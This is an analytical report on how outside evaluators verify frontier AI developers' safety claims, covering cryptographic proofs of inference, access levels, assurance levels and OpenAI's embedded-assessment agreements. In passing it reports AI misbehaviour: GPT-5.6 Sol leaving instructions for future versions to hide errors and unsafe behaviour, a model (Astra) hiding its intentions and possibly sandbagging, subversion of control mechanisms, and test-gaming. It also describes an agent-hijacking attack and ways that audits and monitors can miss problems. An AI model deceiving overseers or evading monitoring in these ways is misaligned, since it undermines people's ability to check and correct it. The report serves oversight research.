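| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Needs a 219 GB key |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Proves one pass over a prompt |
| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens | Estimated from separate parts |
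| Sable, November 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Doesn't fully hide the weights |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion, of which 16 billion are active for each token | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | By default, checks one output token per proof |

The zkLLM figure comes from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, who warn that such results aren't directly comparable because the hardware, security levels and input lengths differ. The 131 seconds reported by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, is a sum of measurements of individual operations on artificial inputs, not the time of a complete run. It also excludes the initial commitment to the weights, which the developer needs to make only once and which would take about half an hour for a model of that size.

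Solberg (2026), who developed a rival system, describes Anthropic's proof system, FlashProve, in *Sable*. FlashProve hides the model's weights and ran on a single GPU. But the proof was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights are public, so it is evidence of what Anthropic can build but doesn't support any score Anthropic has published for Claude.

Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and proving 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The UK institute's hacking test allowed up to 100 million tokens. Proving that many in separate 4,096-token pieces would take one GPU about 26 days and cost about $1,600, which a frontier developer could easily afford. However, these figures are for a model with only 32 billion parameters, and a real hacking attempt builds up a long history, which costs more to prove than short pieces.

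Such a proof would also cover only the model's calculations. An agent's test score depends on what happened when the model's commands ran on another computer, which would have to be proved too. South and colleagues considered proving this second part much harder, even for a simple test in which a model writes code and a computer runs it. Secure hardware looks more practical for agents, because the harness can run inside the enclave with the model.

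The proofs usually apply to a slightly different version of the model. Ordinary AI models use approximate decimal arithmetic, but the proofs' equations need exact whole numbers, so developers first have to convert the model. Sable's converted version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The effect on test scores can be small. Two other converted models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks. But the proof only covers the converted model's score, so a developer should publish the difference between the converted model and the original.

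Solberg warns that each of his proofs leaks a little information, and that about 20,000 proofs would leak enough to expose a closed model's weights. Zero-knowledge methods also do little to keep an evaluator's questions secret. Wang (2026) points out in *NanoZK* that whoever runs the model still sees the prompt. An evaluator who wants to reuse its questions therefore needs an enclave.

### What a valid proof leaves open

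South and colleagues concede that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A proof could confirm Astra's scores on OpenAI's four biological prediction tests, but it could not show that the thresholds were set at the right levels.

A developer that knows the questions in advance can even prepare a model to pass. Luck and colleagues showed that a developer could choose training data so that its model got over 99% on the audit questions and less than 30% on new ones of the same kind. Every cryptographic check would still succeed. They propose using fresh test data that is independent of the model. Liang and colleagues' protocol does this by having the auditor choose the questions only after the developer has committed to its weights. Committing to the full plan, including the pass mark and token budget, and letting outside experts review it before the run would help with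 weak tests. Neither step would stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

**Undisclosed runs.** Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a frontier developer tried 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the best score. The developer could have attached a valid proof to that score without disclosing the other 26. Suppose 27 equally good variants would each answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run. If each gets its own random set of 100 questions, the best will score about 70% on average, by luck alone. In a test for a dangerous ability, a developer could instead publish the lowest score, about 50%.

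The developer can narrow this gap by committing to log every run before it starts and to publish every result, and the enclave can publish results automatically. An evaluator that keeps its questions secret can also count how often anyone has used them. These measures don't reveal tests the developer ran elsewhere. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security devices that could prove particular automated tests ran at regular intervals during training, so a developer could not skip one undetected.

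A proof about a tested model doesn't show that the developer later serves customers the same model. Under Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the developer would also serve customers from an enclave, which would not start unless the hash of the model's weights matched that of the audited model. Parts of this already exist commercially. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure offers a service that attests to the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). The paper also reports that Anthropic has published its own technical approach.

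Checking a random sample of requests takes less computation than proving every one. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model and sends each customer a commitment to some of the calculations behind the answer. The provider stores about 1 KB of data per token and has to prove its work only for the requests that an auditor picks. If a provider used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and each check was certain to expose a substitution, 299 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces the time per check from minutes to milliseconds by examining only a sample of the model's internal values, but this gives a weaker guarantee.

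A hash of the weights may not identify the product. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, could have identical weights and still behave very differently when someone asks for an exploit. Compressing a model to run it more cheaply also changes the hash. An enclave can attest that the compressed version came from the audited one, but not that the two behave the same way. Schnabl and colleagues' compressed Llama did somewhat worse than the original at general knowledge and summarising. The commitment therefore has to cover the filters, system prompt and harness as well as the weights. Each time the developer changes one of these, it has to renew the commitment and decide whether to repeat the test.

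## What each level of access lets an outside evaluator check

Cryptographic proofs can show that a developer ran a particular test on a particular model, but not how the model behaved during training or what went wrong when the company's own staff used it. To check those, an outside evaluator has to examine the model and the company's records, so its access limits how strong its conclusions can be.

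### The ladder of access

| What the evaluator can use | A claim it can now check | A claim still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | The product refuses a certain kind of request | The model couldn't do the task without its safeguards |
| Versions with safeguards removed | The model fails a dangerous task even when nothing blocks it | It was trying its best |
| Raw chain of thought | The model did not voice suspicion of a test or a plan to cheat | It had no such thoughts that it left unwritten |
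| Fine-tuning or weights | Modest further training does not bring out a hidden ability | The developer's training did not encourage bad behaviour |
| Training checkpoints and data | A behaviour first appeared at a certain point, and training rewarded it | The model behaved well when staff used it for real work |
| Internal logs and incident records | Recorded misbehaviour was as rare as the developer reported | The monitors missed nothing |
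| Staff interviews | Staff follow the written procedures in practice | People the evaluator never met would agree |
| Decision documents | The company applied its own release rules | The documents include everything that influenced the decision |

An evaluator can have one kind of access without the kinds above it in the table. For example, a developer could allow interviews but not let anyone fine-tune its models.

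An outside evaluator can check some claims about a product through its public interface. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out online tasks for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. It found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. But if CAISI had found no flaws, that would not have shown what the model could do with its safeguards off.

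An evaluator needs access to a less restricted version of the model to tell whether it couldn't answer a question or refused to. Astra's score on OpenAI's laboratory knowledge test was hard to interpret for this reason. The raw chain of thought helps an evaluator check whether the model failed deliberately, but it is less useful if the model can hide its intentions, as Astra can.

With the weights, or a service that fine-tunes the model on request, an evaluator can try to bring out a hidden ability through training. Without either, it can review the developer's attempt to do so. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's attempt for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI was preparing to publish. METR made 17 recommendations about the fine-tuning tests, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. One was to check a test on laboratory protocols more carefully. An earlier version of that test had overestimated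 the models' performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran all the models. After reading OpenAI's published paper, METR believed the company had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent recommendations. METR could therefore judge the method, but it relied on OpenAI's account of the final runs.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do harm inside the company before release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound because a test run after an incident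 cannot prevent it.

Evaluators can also use training records to trace how a problem began. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator with only the final model might notice this behaviour but could not tell when it started or whether the training had rewarded it.

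Logs of real use let an evaluator check whether models behave the same way in tests as they do in practice. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reason about what a test is for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised OpenAI, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models. An outsider without the logs could have run the same tests correctly without discovering the difference.

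Logs contain only what the company's monitors recorded, so an evaluator also needs to know what the monitors cover. Staff may know about gaps in that coverage that nobody has written down. Decision documents, such as release checklists and records of who raised concerns, are the most direct evidence of whether a company followed its own safety framework. An evaluator can't tell from test results alone whether anyone at the company acted on them.

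### Time and computing power

An evaluator may be granted excellent access but not have enough time to use it. CAISI initially thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, because other protections seemed to block them. After further analysis, it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. If CAISI had had to report before doing that analysis, it would have wrongly described the flaws as harmless.

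Time was also short for the three researchers, two from METR and one from another nonprofit, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first, and six in total after two more visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

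A rough calculation shows why they needed the agents. If a model misbehaves in 0.25% of tasks, the rate OpenAI once published for Sol, an evaluator would have to read about 1,200 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident. At ten minutes each, this would take one person five working weeks. In six eight-hour days, the same person could read 288 transcripts and would have about a 51% chance of seeing an incident.

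Computing budgets matter in the same way, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it raised the token limit in its hacking test. An access agreement should therefore specify the hours on site, the number of staff and the computing budget, as well as what the evaluator may look at.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and trust into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Each level includes the access of the levels below it. In the table, "grey-box" means partial access to a system's inner workings and "white-box" means full access.

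| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, chain of thought, ability to switch off filters, some internal information | Most of what the company says | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, safety cases, staff in several departments | That the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and that the samples are typical | $1 million or more |
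| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine anything, relevant internal messages | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Very little, though an entirely new method of evasion might succeed | Several million dollars a year |

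Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates loose and highly uncertain. The trust column matters most to anyone reading an audit. At AAL-1, an auditor can find a dangerous ability that appears under standard testing, or an obvious mismatch between a company's policy and its documents, but has little chance of detecting intentional concealment.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers are using. This can expose carelessness, cherry-picked results and differences between policy and practice. The auditor would probably miss an undisclosed training run, which an AAL-3 auditor could detect from a full account of the company's computing power. AAL-4 is for situations where the company might be trying hard to cheat, such as under a treaty between the United States and China.

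A higher level of access also protects against generalising from too little evidence. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that a company's best-known product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal model. They also warn that a correct finding can become outdated when the company changes a system prompt, a filter or the available tools.

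They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first such audits. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in protecting trade secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but were very uncertain about both.

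Several of the authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if it became normal. The levels are still useful because they require an auditor to state its assumptions. For example, an auditor's report that it found no undisclosed training runs is very weak evidence at AAL-1 but strong evidence at AAL-3.

### From pledge to agreement

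On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) connects Altman's pledge to public alarm over the Hugging Face attack.

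OpenAI had already tried the idea on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they had to use company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

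*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on or shortly before 22 September the company named four areas and seven principles it wanted for outside assessment, including time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. METR took a more demanding position in October, saying that evaluators running independent experiments on unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

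On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", in words quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These resources include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. The four agreements differ considerably:

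| Assessor | Question | Duration or extent | Material | Staff contact | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Employees OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, subject to redaction and the attestation rule |
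| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its monitors miss? | That one run; a second assessment is not yet agreed | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's attempts in training and tests, and of monitoring records | None in OpenAI's list of METR's access | Report to come |
| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | One report, subject to redaction; nothing on internal-only models |
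| Goodfire | What does a model's internal activity show about problems in training? | Training runs, as the work proceeds | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software | Works on site, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work proceeds |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards, which can include cheating. This is one reason METR's question is a good one.

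### Apollo Research and the attestation rule

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. Apollo will assess whether training encourages subversion, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

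These questions require several levels of access at once. To find out whether training encouraged subversion, Apollo can examine the relevant code and data, the model's reasoning during training where available, and the rewards it received, and can query intermediate checkpoints. But under the agreement, Apollo may investigate only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable.

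OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information from what it publishes, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding makes the company look bad. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation, which Zvi quotes. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI attested to it or Apollo found the gap in the logs. If OpenAI declined and Apollo couldn't access the logs, Apollo couldn't publish the engineer's account, but it could say that OpenAI had declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions.

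This rule is reasonable in some ways, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, and OpenAI is responsible for the accuracy of a formal statement. But interviews are most valuable when they reveal something OpenAI hasn't recorded, which is also when Apollo is least able to confirm it independently. The rule therefore gives OpenAI the most control over the information that is hardest to get any other way.

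Employees may also hesitate to come forward. If Apollo hears from someone OpenAI hasn't approved, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Zvi points out that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give other staff a reason to be cautious.

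### Transluce, METR and Goodfire

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

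Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that fails, Transluce can approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

The public will see less than the committee. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may say publicly if these meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about such models. If it found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models but failed on an unreleased one, it could tell the committee about the failure but not the public. This is a serious limitation, since a model that only employees use may be more capable than any model on sale and can still cause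 harm.

METR has more freedom but a narrower scope. It can set its own priorities for the selected training run and decide how to search for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the actual scope is "less expansive". If METR finds nothing alarming, its conclusion will apply to only one run, although that run is OpenAI's largest of its kind. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of the company's monitors, but they have not settled its scope.

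Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It could find problems that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal, but its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. Zvi thinks this resembles contract work, and it is certainly less like an audit than the other three projects. OpenAI can benefit from the work even if the public never learns enough to judge OpenAI's claims.

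### How far the terms fall short

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the internal Slack messages in which OpenAI staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio also quotes her as saying that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. An ordinary employee isn't usually limited to an approved list of colleagues and doesn't have to leave after six weeks.

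Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired researchers, had watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer. Transluce's description supports him on the main point, though he may well have a grievance against his former employer.

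Some restrictions would be compatible with the pledge, since companies don't let most of their own employees read every message or open every file. The November terms go much further, because OpenAI chooses which parts of the company each assessor examines. An evaluator with an employee's access could follow an unexpected clue from a training run to the team responsible and then to the release decision. Under these agreements, an assessor would often need permission at each step.

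More fundamentally, Zvi objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR could show that a training run produced misbehaviour, and Transluce could show that the tests for it were weak, but neither finding would establish whether OpenAI had broken its own rules by going ahead. The planned second phase of Transluce's work comes closest to checking this. Transluce and OpenAI intend to spend about eight weeks in early 2027 on a further assessment, with information on how test results influence release decisions, but they have not finalised the details.

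The November agreements resemble different AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Apollo's four months and access to training records are close to AAL-2, whereas Transluce's six weeks are closer to AAL-1. In an AAL-2 audit, the auditor also examines release records and talks to staff in several departments. Because OpenAI has divided the work among organisations with different terms, the four reports together will not amount to one AAL-2 audit of the company.

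### OpenAI's reasons and the case for a first phase

OpenAI says there are no established standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It told the US public broadcaster NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request formal statements about things they learn informally. It also says its rules are an attempt to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the integrity of the assessments.

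Confidentiality is a legitimate concern because evaluators may work with several competing developers, and CNA notes that AI companies worry that people who have worked inside one could take its secrets to another. That risk justifies company devices, screening and some redactions. It is a weaker reason to stop a vetted evaluator from talking to a willing employee on OpenAI's premises, where the information need not leave the building.

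OpenAI links the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Zvi says the company did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September, which he takes as a sign that it may be retreating from that stronger promise, though he hopes he is wrong. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, but it is voluntary, and agreeing to outside assessment does not commit a company to giving assessors employee-like access.

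Zvi nevertheless welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible partners and gave them questions worth investigating. Nathan Calvin, who also criticized the narrow scope, considers them reasonable if they lead to broader collaborations. The summer trial supports this view. METR and Redwood each had one researcher and three weeks, and they found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has since patched those that affected its production safeguards.

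Apollo and Transluce can also tell readers when restrictions have affected their conclusions, an important improvement on that trial, in which METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as evaluations of models that add evidence about their capabilities and safeguards. A year later, OpenAI is also letting outsiders examine how it trains those models and how they behave inside the company.

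## Who chooses, pays and edits the outside evaluator

OpenAI chose the four organisations that are assessing it, negotiated what each may examine, and can ask for redactions before they publish. An evaluator with more access can reach better-informed conclusions, but the public learns of those conclusions from a report that the developer may have influenced.

### Why an evaluator needs both access and independence

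The argument that an outside check needs both has four steps:

1. Most people who rely on an evaluation cannot see the record, so they have to rely on the evaluator's word.
2. A clean report is good evidence only if the evaluator would probably have found a serious problem had there been one. This takes access, time and skill.
3. The evaluator must also have been willing and able to report the problem. This takes freedom to choose what to examine, draw conclusions and publish them.
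4. Readers need to know how much access and freedom the evaluator had, because an honest report and a censored one can look the same.

If the argument is right, an evaluator needs access to gather enough evidence for its findings, and independence for outsiders to trust them.

The earlier calculation for a clean test result also shows how access and independence combine. Suppose again that there is a 30% chance of a serious problem and that evaluators never raise false alarms. The detection rate is now *f* × *r*, where *f* is the probability that the evaluator finds the problem and *r* is the probability that it reports what it has found. The table gives the chance that the problem exists despite a clean report:

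| | Reports every problem it finds | Reports half of them |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 80% of problems | 7.9% | 20.5% |
| Finds 30% of problems | 23.1% | 26.7% |

An evaluator with excellent access that withholds about half of its findings leaves readers almost as uncertain as one with poor access that can publish freely. I invented the numbers to illustrate the argument, and I know of no measurement of *r* for an AI evaluator.

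The argument applies mostly to reports that find no problems. If evaluators are pressured only to reassure, readers can still believe them when they report a problem.

METR had access without full independence in its autumn assessment of Anthropic. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that no bottleneck seemed likely to stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi points out. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", according to ETV Bharat. METR agrees that it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

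It is hard to tell which conclusion would have suited Anthropic. Rapid progress might appeal to investors before a share offering, but it brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. We therefore can't treat the finding as an admission against Anthropic's own interest.

SecureBio later compared o3 and o1 on its virology test and found an improvement that OpenAI's own figures had not shown. It needed only the questions and the ability to put them to both models. That access is not enough to measure how fast a company is progressing, which requires data on unreleased models. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, also argues that some systemic risks can't be detected through an API, and that finding them requires access to weights and infrastructure.

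How much access an evaluator needs depends on the claim, and a report written under restrictions can still be informative. The argument against restrictions is strongest when a developer cites an evaluator's silence as evidence of safety.

### Who picks the evaluator and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to their funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves, and outside organisations ran the other 166 or so. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and in some cases a developer funds an organisation that helps evaluate it. Much of the money comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study covers only relationships that evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss others.

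The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by the company or by vendors it selected. This is slightly too strong, since government institutes also test models. But outsiders generally need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

A developer's choice of evaluator can skew the evidence even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose two firms are equally competent, but one specialises in finding flaws in monitoring and the other in testing models' knowledge of biology. A developer with weak monitoring can hire the biology specialist and receive an accurate, favourable report. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the developers, leaves room for this kind of choice. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends outside assessments "where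 appropriate", to confirm safety claims, add independent methods or supplement a company's expertise.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This makes it clear what a result means, because readers can see which claim the evaluator examined. But a developer could avoid an awkward investigation by never making the relevant claim, so someone else should also be able to add claims for evaluators to test.

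Payment is the most familiar conflict of interest. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work directly, citing its importance and urgency, but said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources" (CNBC, 2026).

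METR, by contrast, accepts no payment for assessing risks. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, so it is unlikely to need any one developer's money. But developers give it free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*. If a developer withdrew them, METR's other work could suffer along with its evaluations. Readers could better judge this dependence if evaluators disclosed the value of their free tokens.

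### Who controls the text

Developers can influence a report through confidentiality agreements, redactions or a right of approval, and readers can notice some of these influences more easily than others. Suppose an evaluator wants to write that "the monitoring was inadequate, because it missed 12 of 40 incidents in March". Under a confidentiality agreement, the evaluator may need the developer's consent to publish the figures. With a right to redact, the developer can remove them, but readers may learn that something is missing. A developer with a right to approve the whole text could also insist on a milder word than "inadequate" without readers knowing.

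The last of these is full editorial control, the power to decide what an evaluation report says. Both companies publicly disclaimed it in September. Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

The following month, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two anonymous people familiar with the private negotiations. They said that as recently as 5 October the companies wanted strict editorial control because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets or that evaluators' staff would take secrets to competitors. One of them said the companies were also discussing having their own employees watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator at one company from working at another at the same time. One person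 said that by 8 October talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it confirmed that with new firms it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. If that rule applies to Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, Anthropic both pays the firm and has the right to approve what it publishes.

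OpenAI told Reuters it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. This is narrower than editorial control, but how much OpenAI can remove still depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters also saw a type of contract already in use that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but in this case the confidential information may be evidence that a model is dangerous.

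The report on the attack on Hugging Face shows these pressures in practice. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They said that OpenAI's feedback did not lead them to remove anything else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received.

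A developer's comments on a draft report can make it more accurate, and a sensible evaluator will ask for them. But they can also change the report's emphasis and tone, which affect how worried readers become. Readers who see only the final version cannot tell which changes corrected mistakes and which softened the message. Publishing the comments alongside the report, with confidential details removed, would help readers tell the difference.

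### Jobs and future access

According to Reuters, the researchers also disclosed that their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report was influenced by the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. METR had taken no payment from OpenAI for the work, and the disclosure is unusually direct evidence that an evaluator can feel pressure even when the developer isn't paying it.

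Their concern was partly for the public, because a harsh report might mean that nobody gets to investigate the next incident, but it still gives developers influence over what evaluators write. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the relationship as a "lopsided power dynamic", and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. The problem predates embedded evaluation. Deb Raji, a researcher and AI auditor, told a workshop in 2024 that auditors lacked protection against retaliation, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024).

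Individual evaluators may also hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. People also move from developers to evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, which credits him in a report that evaluated OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model.

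These moves have benefits, since someone who has worked at a developer may know where it keeps its records and which explanations are implausible. None of the examples shows that anyone changed a finding, but a reader would reasonably want to know about the moves.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026, and a spokesperson told CNBC it was for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say they believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators.

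Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared this would let the company "cut corners on safety behind closed doors". OpenAI disputed the characterisation and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

The stated reasons may describe the same events. An employee who gave an evaluator internal information without permission could have violated company policy while trying to make the evaluation more accurate. To judge the dismissals fairly, an outsider would need to know what information the employees shared, whether the evaluators were entitled to it, and how OpenAI treats similar breaches unrelated to safety. The published statements don't include these details.

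OpenAI could make other employees less wary of talking to evaluators by publishing clear rules on what they may say and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to write common rules for these relationships. On 4 December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1, or "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", a standard and checklist listed in Transluce's *Governance*. METR staff contributed to it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as covering the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations.

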